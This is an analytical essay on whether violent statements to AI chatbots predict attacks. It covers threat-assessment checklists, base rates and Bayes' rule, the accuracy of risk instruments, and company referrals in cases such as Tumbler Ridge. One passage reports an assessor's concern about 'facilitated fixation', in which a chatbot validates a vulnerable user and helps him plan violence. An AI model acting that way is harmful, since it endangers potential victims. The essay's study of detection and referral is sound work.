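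The behaviour a chatbot can see can be ambiguous. According to Mother Jones, the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union would be busiest. A student hoping to avoid a queue might also ask when the union is busiest. The three together are much more worrying, but a model would have to connect them across conversations.

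In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers saw descriptions of gun violence, but they probably didn't know that police had once gone to the suspect's home after she started a fire, that police had at one point confiscated guns there and later returned them, or that she had been hospitalised involuntarily. OpenAI says it found her second ChatGPT account only after the attack.

AI models can recognise warning behaviours when somebody else has collected the evidence. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, gave the now outdated GPT-4o a guide to the TRAP-18 and a 2,850-word file on one real case. Two trained assessors took 3 and 2.5 hours to code the file, while the model took less than two minutes and agreed with both on all eight warning behaviours. In five further runs, its answers on fixation, identification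 and last resort varied, but it found leakage and a direct threat every time, so each run would have met the checklist's threshold for active management. The study did not test whether the model could predict violence, and a user's chat is seldom as complete as a case file.

Human coders have also struggled with missing information. In one study that Allely and Wicks review, Brugh and colleagues applied the TRAP-18 to jihadist attackers using only public sources. For 12 of the 18 items, including leakage, fixation and last resort, coders chose "unknown" more often than "present" or "absent". Under the checklist's rules, three of the attackers would have received neither monitoring nor active management.

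Some attackers reveal a lot in writing. Kupper and Meloy searched the manifestos of 30 lone offenders for the checklist's items, relying only on the language of the texts (*TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*). *Preattack warning behaviors in the digital space* (2025) describes a search for the eight warning behaviours in one American killer's posts on YouTube, Twitter and a forum for fans of the Columbine school shooting. But people who write manifestos or seek fame want others to know what they think, and only 30% of the shooters in the FBI's study had prepared a manifesto, video or similar message.

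### Whether telling a chatbot counts as leakage

Leakage means telling a third party, and Meloy and O'Toole say third parties are "typically other people", which does not rule out a chatbot. They include diaries and journals, and they allow for means of communication that nobody had yet invented. In one of their examples, Sirhan Sirhan repeatedly wrote "RFK must die" in his diary in the months before he killed Robert Kennedy in 1968. Meloy and O'Toole also require that professionals could have discovered the leakage before the attack, so a chat about killing someone would count if the company or the police could find it in time.

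Telling a chatbot, though, offers a different chance to prevent violence than telling a friend. A friend may know whether the speaker owns a gun and can go to see him or call his parents. But Meloy and O'Toole regard the untrained listener as the weak link in acting on leakage, because friends and relatives tend to assume that the speaker was joking or to deny what they heard. Software that scans chats has no personal tie to the speaker that would discourage a report, and it can pass the text to a trained reviewer.

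People may also have different reasons for leaking to a chatbot than to a friend. Meloy and O'Toole suggest that some attackers want to frighten people or get attention, while others cannot contain their excitement or anxiety. A private chat with a chatbot frightens nobody, but it could relieve anxiety and may also be exciting. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that getting technical information from a chatbot gave insecure people a feeling of power. The share of attackers who confided in friends is therefore a poor guide to how many would confide in a chatbot.

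Mother Jones interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada for its 2026 article, which treats violent chats as a new and larger form of leakage. Andrea Ringrose, an assessor in Vancouver, was more concerned about the chatbot's effect on the user. She described "facilitated fixation", in which a chatbot validates a vulnerable person's feelings and helps him make a plan. If she is right, the chatbot may be strengthening a warning behaviour while also recording one. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) also treats AI as an environment where people can radicalise, and questions whether monitoring online channels and assessing behaviour are still enough to find them.

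Anyone can report a threatening post on social media, but normally only the AI company can see a chat. One of the assessors described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible workplace violence. Investigators learned of the chats only after opening the cases for other reasons. Business plans largely keep customers' conversations even from the AI provider. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor such accounts for safety, but someone in the industry told the magazine that providers look only in exceptional circumstances. If an employee used one of these accounts to write about attacking a colleague, probably no human would read it.

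## How often do people who voice violent thoughts act on them?

Thoughts of killing someone are common. In 1993, 68% of American undergraduates surveyed by the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported having had at least one, according to *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a paper on a questionnaire about violent thoughts. The Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, gives the figures as 73% of men and 66% of women, and 79% and 58% when the researchers repeated the study. The psychologist David Buss later led a larger study of 5,000 people, including 375 murderers, according to the University of Texas's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). His book reported that 91% of men and 84% of women had fantasised about killing someone, according to Times Higher Education's *Theory of the killer-instinct in our genes dismissed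 as 'bullshit'*.

Buss and his colleague Joshua Duntley argue that these fantasies help people play out a situation and make better decisions about it. If they are right, imagining a murder gives some people good reasons not to commit one.

The figures above cover a whole lifetime and include passing thoughts, and figures for shorter periods are lower. University of Cambridge researchers who followed a group of teenagers found that, at age 20, 14% of the men and 5.5% of the women had thought in the past month about killing someone they knew. *Study reveals how many Americans consider using a gun* (HealthDay, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,000 American adults, in which 7% had at some point thought about shooting another person and 3%, equivalent to 8.7 million people, had thought about it in the past year.

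Killings are far rarer. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male*, a psychiatric case report, cites a worldwide murder rate of 6.1 per 100,000 people in 2022. At that rate, fewer than four people in 1,000 would commit murder over 60 years, even if every murder had a different killer. Brian Hicks, who led the American survey, said that the small proportion who act on such thoughts cause tens of thousands of gun deaths and injuries a year. Even if a different person among the 8.7 million caused each death or injury, about 99% of them would have shot nobody that year.

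Serious steps short of killing seem to be much more common. Of the Americans who had considered shooting someone, 8% said they had taken a gun to a particular place with the idea of using it. *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* describes a survey of 5,726 Chinese adolescents in which 9.9% reported thoughts of murder, 2.8% a plan, 1.3% some preparation and 0.6% an attempt. If everyone who reported an attempt had also reported the thought, about 6% of those with murderous thoughts had tried to act on them. That is hard to reconcile with how rare murder is, unless nearly all the attempts failed, some students counted ordinary fights as attempts, or some made up their answers.

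*Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (2025) notes that people who have violent thoughts tend to be more aggressive and hostile. Among convicted offenders, those with homicidal thoughts were more likely to have committed a variety of serious crimes, according to Iowa State University's *Offenders deadly thoughts may hold answer reducing crime*. A violent thought may therefore be a stronger sign of risk in someone with a record of violence than in an undergraduate.

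All of these surveys asked about violent thoughts, which most people keep to themselves. Only 21% of the Americans who had thought about shooting someone had told another person. People who tell someone could be more dangerous than those who stay silent, because they are closer to acting, or less dangerous, because they want help to stop. The surveys therefore can't be used to estimate how often people who type violent statements to a chatbot act on them.

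### Violent thoughts that people dread

Some people who describe violent thoughts are terrified of them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurring, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and usually repeat certain acts (compulsions) to relieve the anxiety. In harm-related OCD, the obsession is about hurting someone. A new mother might keep picturing herself stabbing her baby. The image horrifies her, so she hides the knives, avoids being alone with the child, and repeatedly asks her husband whether he thinks she is dangerous.

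Clinicians generally regard people with harm-related OCD as no more likely than anyone else to do what they fear. To distinguish OCD from a real threat, they look at how the person responds to the violent thought. Someone with harm-related OCD finds it repugnant and tries hard to prevent it from coming true, while someone who poses a threat is more likely to find it satisfying or justified, and may begin to plan. Clinicians' reassurance applies only to the obsessive thoughts, and a person with OCD can still be violent for other reasons, such as drunken anger. Clinicians also check for psychosis, because a mother who believes her baby is possessed, for example, needs urgent help.

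"I keep thinking about stabbing my baby" looks like a statement of intent, and software that searches for violent content would probably flag it. Questionnaires can also mix people who have unwanted violent thoughts with people who welcome them, because researchers usually define violent ideation to include both. If the thought is unwanted, an alarmed refusal could confirm the mother's fear that she is a monster. Repeated reassurance isn't a good answer either, because asking for it is a common compulsion, and each comforting reply can strengthen the urge to ask again.

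### Bayes' rule and rare attacks

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change an estimate of risk. It is simplest when written with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A one in five chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

**odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio**

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 1,000,000 users make a violent statement and that 20 of them would go on to attack someone. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 16 of the 20 attackers and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people. Its positive predictive value would be 16 divided by 10,016, or 0.16%.

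The odds form gives the same answer. Before the flag, the odds that a user is an attacker are 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 1%, which is 80. Multiplying the two gives odds of 80 to 50,000, or 1 to 625. A flagged user is about 80 times more likely to be an attacker than before the flag, but is still almost certainly harmless.

For one in ten flagged people to be an attacker, the detector would need a likelihood ratio of about 5,600. If it still caught 16 of the 20 attackers, it could wrongly flag only about 144 of the other 999,980 users.

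The result depends heavily on the base rate. This table shows how it changes with the number of users who would attack, given the same detector and a million users in total.

| Attackers among the users | Attackers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flagged users who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
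| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The invented figure of 20 attackers in a million could easily be too low, but even if the true number were 50 times as high, more than nine in ten flagged users would be harmless. If about 1 in 80 of the whole group were attackers, half of the flagged users would be attackers.

A company can start from a higher base rate by looking for a further sign among the people it has already flagged, because the odds after one sign become the starting odds for the next. Among the German students, planning and preparation were about 15 times as common in the school shooters as in the other students who had alarmed people. A sign that strong would raise the flagged users' chance of being attackers from 0.16% to about 2%. Another equally strong sign would raise it to about 26%.

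Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs only works if each sign adds new information. A novelist writing about a murder may describe the killer's anger, his victim's daily routine and the gun he buys. These three signs share one innocent explanation, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the danger.

The choice of test data can hide this problem. If a company tested the same detector on 1,000 chats from attackers and 1,000 from harmless users, the detector would flag 800 of the first group and ten of the second. Almost 99% of the flags would be correct, but only because half the test chats came from attackers.

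### How accurate real instruments are

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than using the base rate alone. The invented detector fails that standard. Assuming that all 1,000,000 users were harmless would lead to 20 mistakes, while trusting the detector would lead to about 10,000.

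Counting mistakes this way treats them as equally bad. Missing a murderer is plainly worse than asking a harmless person an unnecessary question, so a detector that makes more mistakes can still be worth having. But their standard shows why being right about 99% of users is no achievement for a detector.

The detector's likelihood ratio of 80 is also much higher than real instruments achieve. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples, totalling nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. Psychiatric hospitals, courts and parole boards use these instruments, and a team of professionals typically takes many hours to complete one. The instruments for predicting violence classed 92% of those who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. Their likelihood ratio is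 therefore only about 1.4.

Of the people these instruments classed as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent. This figure is much higher than 0.16% because the people assessed were far more dangerous to begin with. In the typical sample, 32% of all those assessed became violent, so a moderate or high rating raised the estimated risk by only nine percentage points. Among the million chatbot users, a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would raise a flagged user's estimated risk from 20 to about 29 in a million.

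Flagging only people rated high-risk would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of those who became violent. When Fazel and colleagues excluded the moderate-risk group from the analysis, specificity rose from 36% to 72%. They concluded that the instruments were good at identifying people at low risk but should not be the only basis for detaining or releasing anyone.

A newer review found little sign of improvement. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. One measure of accuracy was the chance that a person who later reoffends violently has a higher score than a person who doesn't, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin. The four instruments with enough good-sized studies averaged between 64% and 72%. The researchers judged 49 of the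 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, so even these modest results may be too favourable.

Suicide research has better data because suicide and self-harm leave hospital and death records that researchers can check in very large numbers. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms mostly used health records, insurance claims and national registries. The table compares the algorithms' results in cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, with those of the violence instruments and the invented detector.

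| Instrument | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence risk tools (Fazel and colleagues) | 92% | 36% | 1.4 | 32% | 41% |
| Suicide algorithms (Spittal and colleagues) | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm algorithms (Spittal and colleagues) | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Invented chat detector | 80% | 99% | 80 | 0.002% | 0.16% |

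The suicide algorithms missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide, and about 94% of the people they flagged did not die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues also calculated what percentage of flagged people would die by suicide if the likelihood ratio were 10. It would be 0.1% in the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, and 17% among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves.

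One of the studies, using a sample of about 3.75 million from American outpatient mental health care, reached a likelihood ratio of about 850 for suicide within 90 days, far higher than the rest. Two other American studies of similar size and population had ratios of only 11 and 13, so the result may not be repeated elsewhere. The chat detector would need a ratio more than six times as high as 850 for one flag in ten to be correct.

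Predicting when someone will act is harder than predicting whether they ever will. About 6.5% of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks, when extra care would be most useful. Fewer people act in a shorter period, so predictions produce more false alarms for each correct one. A company that refers users to the police only when harm looks imminent has the same problem, unless it also has more specific evidence of when they will act.

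None of these instruments used a private conversation in which someone described what they were about to do, and a chat could be much more informative than an insurance claim. But everyone in the invented group of a million has already said something violent, so the detector can't achieve its likelihood ratio by picking out violent language. It would have to separate users who mean what they say from users who don't, and no result from suicide or violence research suggests that this would be easy.

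### How many users this could involve

The best public figure for scale concerns suicide. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at about 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million users at the time.

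The invented example illustrates why the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially. For example, if a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000, those errors would come to 0.1% of all users, two-thirds of the published figure.

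OpenAI gave no comparable estimate for users who talk about harming other people. Its count of police referrals can't provide one because OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and has promised "relevant data" on violence prevention, but it has not said which figures it will include.

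The suicide estimate shows that a small percentage of users can be a large number of people. If violent statements about others were a tenth as common as signs of suicidal planning, about 120,000 people would make one every week. A detector with 99% specificity, run on all 800 million users, would wrongly flag about 8 million of them each week.

### Managing a case without forecasting an attack

In response to these figures, threat assessors say their job is to manage worrying cases, not to forecast who will attack. A man who talks about killing his former manager may need help finding work, treatment for depression or somewhere else to keep his guns. An assessor can arrange these without deciding whether he is planning an attack, because they could prevent one and may do him some good even if he isn't.

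Research on prediction partly supports this view. Fazel and colleagues thought the violence instruments were moderately good at guiding treatment and management, but opposed relying on them to decide who should be locked up. Spittal and colleagues went further and advised hospitals not to use a risk score to choose which self-harm patients get help. They recommended assessing every patient's needs, treating reducible risks, and offering follow-up care that has worked in trials.

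A weak signal can justify a response that burdens people very little. In the invented example, the flagged users include 625 harmless people for every attacker. If the assistant asked each flagged user a question that takes a minute to answer, harmless users would spend about ten hours answering for every attacker asked. If the question had even a 1% chance of stopping an attack, preventing one would take about 1,000 hours of harmless people's time, which would be well worth it. Police visits to the same 625 people would be clearly unjustified, particularly as some could turn violent.

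But the threat assessors' reply doesn't remove the need to predict, because somebody still has to choose which cases to manage by judging who is more likely to be dangerous. A company would also have far more cases than an assessor. If its reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 10,016 flags in the example, they would need about 1,700 hours and could still fail to recognise the 16 attackers. It is also hard to tell whether management works, since most of the people it covers would never have attacked anyone.

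Brief responses can also do harm, depending on how the assistant words them. A warning about violence might convince the mother with OCD that she really is a danger to her baby. The assistant could instead ask whether the thoughts frighten her or whether she wants to act on them, which would take no longer and would give her a chance to explain.

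## Do the words people type predict what they do?

The instruments used to predict violence and suicide perform poorly, and they mostly rely on records such as diagnoses and past convictions. Unlike those records, a chat contains the person's own account of what they are thinking and, sometimes, planning. Researchers have tried to predict behaviour from people's words in letters, manifestos, forum posts and suicide notes.

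To do this, they collect texts by people whose later behaviour they know, and look for differences between those who acted and those who did not. They then need to test these differences on texts by new people, because a computer can nearly always find some difference between two small sets of texts. If several attackers in a sample happened to write about their dogs, a program could learn to treat mentions of dogs as a warning sign. The new texts should also include attackers in roughly their real proportion, because with equal numbers of attackers and non-attackers, false alarms make up a smaller share of the warnings than they would in practice.

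### Letters, manifestos and suicide notes

Suicide research has directly tested whether readers can tell a sincere statement from an insincere one. In *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, John Pestian and colleagues (2010) collected 33 notes by people who had killed themselves and 33 by healthy people asked to write one. Mental health professionals classified 63% of the notes correctly and trainees 49%, which is no better than guessing. The best computer program classified 78% correctly.

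That is a good result for a task that professionals find hard, but it would help little where sincere statements are rare. If the program was equally accurate on both kinds of note, its likelihood ratio was 78% divided by 22%, or about 3.5. In the invented group of a million users, 20 of them attackers, a signal of that strength would raise a flagged user's risk from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 14,000. The comparison with chats is also loose, because the healthy writers were trying to sound suicidal, whereas a user who is joking may not try to sound dangerous and so may be easier to recognise.

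Some researchers who study online posts never find out what the writers did. In a competition that Ayah Zirikly and colleagues describe in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, teams built programs to rate the suicide risk of people who had posted on Reddit, a discussion site. Human readers' ratings counted as the correct answers. A program could match those ratings every time and still be wrong about who would attempt suicide, because the readers might be wrong. An AI company that trained a detector on its own reviewers' decisions would have the same problem.

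In *Improving Prediction of Suicide and Accidental Death After Discharge*, Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2016) used real deaths at a realistic base rate. They analysed hospital notes on about 458,000 patients, 235 of whom later died by suicide. Patients whose notes contained more positive language had about a 30% lower risk of suicide. But hospital staff wrote the notes, so the study measured how staff described patients, not what patients said. A 30% difference is also far too small to identify which individuals will die by suicide.

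For violence, one of the main tools is *The Grievance Dictionary*, a word list that Isabelle van der Vegt and colleagues (2021) built with advice from threat assessors. It contains about 20,500 words in 22 categories, including desperation, fixation, planning and weaponry, and software counts how often words from each category appear in a text. Several categories appeared at different rates in texts by violent and non-violent people. The researchers called the tool's performance at sorting texts promising but said it needed improvement. Counting words is limited because a thriller and a real plan could score the same on planning and weaponry.

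The table sets these studies beside two earlier ones on letters and manifestos.

| Study | Texts | Outcome | Result | Realistic base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues | Letters from 86 people to members of Congress | Whether the writer sought an encounter | Those who did had made fewer threats | No, half the writers had sought one |
| Kupper and Meloy | Manifestos of 30 lone offenders | None, since all were offenders | Warning signs were present in the texts | No, there was no harmless group |
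| van der Vegt and colleagues | Texts by violent and non-violent people | Whether the writer was violent | Several word categories differed | No |
| Pestian and colleagues | 66 suicide notes | Whether the note was genuine | 78% correct | No, half were genuine |
| Zirikly and colleagues | Reddit posts | Readers' ratings of risk | Measures agreement with readers only | No, nobody checked what the writers did |
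| McCoy and colleagues | Hospital notes on about 458,000 patients | Death by suicide | 30% lower risk with more positive language | Yes, but staff wrote the notes |

Chats could be more informative than any of these texts because they are private and dated, and can run for months. A modern language model can also use context, so it may be less likely than a word counter to mistake a thriller for a plan. But people usually write suicide notes and manifestos after they have decided to act. A company has to judge people who may not have decided anything yet, which is probably harder.

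### Four users whom companies flagged

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed alarming words in the attacker's ChatGPT account long before the attack. Its automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. The company banned the account. But O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government after the attack that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

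About a dozen employees debated that decision, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper citing the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the account's activity pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that on February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school, five of them students, before killing herself. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who opened new accounts had missed her second account.

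The reviewers may well have been right that no attack was imminent, since the shooting was eight months away. But because they saw no imminent plan, the case never reached anyone who could have looked into it. Still, the danger is clearer in hindsight than it can have been in June 2025. Judging whether the employees who wanted a referral were good at recognising danger would require knowing how many other accounts had alarmed them as much, and how many of those users never hurt anyone.

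A referral also might not have prevented the attack. Police already knew the household and had once confiscated guns there. In October 2026, US authorities charged a Washington State man with conspiring with the attacker to plan the shooting. If the charge is true, at least one other person knew of the plan, as was usually the case in the school attacks the Secret Service studied.

A Florida man's statements to ChatGPT were much more specific. Over about two months, the 25-year-old former financial analyst described a plan to kill his former girlfriend and then himself. He claimed to have bought weapons and gave details about tracking her schedule and location, according to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). He also said when he would carry out the plan, according to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos*, a news agency story based on the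 arrest papers. OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed it to the county sheriff in May 2026.

Besides the chats, the detectives had a series of harassing anonymous messages that the woman had kept, which contained details that pointed to him. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning the court did not formally convict him, and sentenced him to eight years of probation. He must wear an electronic monitor for two years, stay away from the woman, own no weapons and attend a programme for people who abuse their partners.

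His plea confirms that he threatened and stalked her, but not that he would have killed her. His lawyer said he owned none of the guns he had described, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The referral still looks well justified. McEwan and colleagues found that, among stalkers who were rejected former partners, threats were one of the best predictors of violence. He was also already harassing her, which police had reason to stop whether or not he meant to carry out the plan.

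In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over chats that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking, and police neither charged nor detained him, according to Dominican Republic Post. He may have been joking, but someone who meant the threat would also have good reason to call it a joke. The case may also be a poor guide to how Anthropic treats threats against strangers, because the alleged target was the head of the company.

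*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) uses the arrest report to describe the case of the Florida woman whom Anthropic reported a month later. On September 26 she allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the statements for human reviewers because they were so severe, and the reviewers contacted the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on September 30. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a diary.

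A threat assessor would take the second message seriously, since getting a weapon can be preparation for an attack. But a person can also buy a weapon for ordinary reasons and mention it in a diary the day after writing something furious. The criminal case may not settle which happened here. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* explains that the Florida law covers written threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A conviction would establish that she made such a threat, but not whether she was going to attack anybody.

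Police became involved in three of these four cases before anyone was killed. That may have saved lives, but it also means nobody can know what those three users would have done if the companies had not reported them.

### What makes a company call the police

Under its older referral test, OpenAI seems to have looked for a target, a means and a time in the conversation. The invented user who wants to stab a housemate names a target and a means but no time, while the Florida man gave all three.

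Such a test makes some sense because someone who has decided whom to attack, how and when has probably thought about it for longer than someone who is merely furious. Police can also use the details to warn the target or check whether the person has the weapon. But a detailed threat doesn't prove that the person can carry it out, as the Florida man's missing guns suggest.

The test can miss people who prepare an attack without discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Many of the shooters in the FBI's study, for example, would have had little need to ask about the place or the weapon. O'Leary similarly explained that the criteria were made more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning these details. Mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it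 banned in June 2025.

She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the shooting, so the criteria had probably begun to change before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by rechecking accounts it had banned under the older criteria.

Small differences in wording could also change many decisions. After the attack, The Standard quoted OpenAI's threshold as a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm, while O'Leary wrote of planning that was credible *and* imminent. A detailed plan to attack someone next summer would meet the first version but not the second. By April 2026, OpenAI was describing its threshold as an imminent and credible *risk*, which lets reviewers count signs of danger in a user who has described no plan. Read strictly, "imminent" would still rule out a referral eight months before an attack,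 so if the company really would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today, its reviewers must be reading the word loosely.

Anthropic's published wording is broader. According to Constantin, its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The harm need not be imminent. However, the company might refer far fewer people to the police than the policy allows.

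A looser test catches more attackers and more harmless people. Of the 10,016 users whom the hypothetical detector flagged, 16 were attackers. Suppose that reviewers would refer four attackers and ten harmless people under a strict test, and ten attackers and 400 harmless people under a looser one. The looser test would give police a chance to stop six more attacks, but they would also investigate 390 more harmless people, or 65 for each additional attacker. The share of referrals that involved a real attacker would fall from 29% to about 2%.

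Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what police do with a referral. A chance to prevent a murder seems to justify 65 short conversations, but not 65 armed visits or felony charges. A company that loosens its test therefore needs some idea of how police will respond to its reports.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports the only count OpenAI has published, which is more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Based on the 2025 figure of roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about one referral for every four million users over the three months. Referrals are rare even under the looser criteria, but we can't tell from this count whether OpenAI referred the right people. The company has not published how many of them had a weapon or a plan, how many faced charges, or how many were joking.

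For teenagers, OpenAI also has a way to tell someone who knows the user without involving the police. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their accounts to a child's have received an alert if the company deactivates the child's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house. There is no equivalent for adults, so when OpenAI deactivates an adult's account, it often has to choose between a police referral and telling nobody.

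All of this depends on reviewers having time to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group who had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. If 120,000 people a week made violent statements about others, spending ten minutes on each person would take 500 full-time reviewers. A backlog is especially harmful when the test is whether harm is imminent, because the person may have already killed someone by the time a reviewer reads the threat.

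Lawsuits give companies a reason to refer more people. The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 for failing to prevent the Tumbler Ridge attack, and victims' families have filed their own suits. Florida sued in June over ChatGPT's design and safety. Some cases concern what the chatbot told the user more than what the company failed to report. The San Mateo Daily Journal describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT worsened the paranoid delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother.

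Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to set up surveillance of chats would probably go too far. But she did not dismiss the worry that AI gives would-be attackers information they could not get before.

### The missing counts

Known cases show that violent statements to a chatbot can precede violence and that a company's software can flag them months ahead, but not how often this happens. Calculating a flag's positive predictive value and sensitivity requires the counts in this table, very few of which are public.

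| | Attacked someone | Attacked nobody |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Known if the company or an investigation reveals it, as with Tumbler Ridge | Almost all unknown, apart from a few who were arrested or spoke to a newspaper |
| **Not flagged** | Known only if investigators find the chats afterwards | Almost every user, including an unknown number who made violent statements |

The cases that become public are a badly skewed sample, because police usually search a person's chats after something terrible has happened, and nobody searches the chats of people who have done nothing. Florida prosecutors reviewed the Florida State University gunman's chat logs after the shooting, and the state then opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). In March 2026,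 prosecutors in another case presented dozens of messages between ChatGPT and a former professional football player whose girlfriend had been found dead in their Tennessee home.

Suppose a company flagged five people who went on to attack someone and 5,000 who did not. If newspapers reported all five attackers and only five of the harmless users, a reader would conclude that half of flagged users are dangerous, when the true share is about 0.1%.

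The easiest missing information to collect is what happened after each referral. Police could tell the company whether they found a weapon, evidence of a plan or a person already known to them. The company could then publish the totals, without identifying anyone, alongside the numbers of users it flagged, reviewed and banned for violence against others. These figures would show whether referrals usually uncover something serious, but not what the people referred would have done if police had not stepped in.

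For that, researchers would need to follow people whom the company flagged but did not refer. An independent team could match their accounts to court records under strict confidentiality, much as Warren and colleagues traced the later convictions of people who had made threats to kill. The group would have to be very large. If a study finds no attacks, a standard rule of thumb is that the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of people followed. If none of 2,000 banned users attacked anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 670. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 50,000 would require following about 150,000 users and finding no attacks.

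To measure how many attackers a company misses, investigators could take every targeted attack in a given year, find out which attackers had discussed violence with the company's AI assistant, and ask the company which of those it had flagged. If 40 attackers had discussed violence with the assistant and the company had flagged ten of them, its sensitivity would be 25%. The study would have to count attackers whose chats looked entirely ordinary separately, because no system that reads chats could have caught them.

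The company would also need reviewers to read a random sample of unflagged chats. Software that flags certain phrases may miss people who describe a plan calmly or indirectly, and the sample would help estimate how many. Most people in the sample would be harmless too, but without them nobody can tell how common violent statements are among users who never hurt anyone.

Any such figures would go out of date as users learned what companies do. After the Florida woman's arrest, the sheriff warned that users are "never truly anonymous". The more widely people believe that, the fewer serious planners are likely to confide in a chatbot, while people who type in a rage or as a joke may carry on much as before. A flag would then be weaker evidence of danger, even if the software stayed the same.

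## When does stated intent change whether answering is worth the risk?

A violent statement can make a user many times more likely to be dangerous and still leave them almost certainly harmless. Whether it should change the assistant's answer also depends on how much the answer would help an attacker and what a refusal would cost everyone else. A simple rule combines these, using four quantities:

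- *p* is the chance that the user means harm.
- *u* is the uplift, here the added chance of harm if a user who means harm gets the answer.
- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *B* is the benefit of the answer to a harmless user.

If the user means harm, answering adds an expected harm of u × H. If the user is harmless, answering provides a benefit of B. Refusing is better when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit:

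**p × u × H > (1 − p) × B**

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + uH) > B, and dividing by (B + uH) gives the rule:

**refuse when p > B / (B + uH)**

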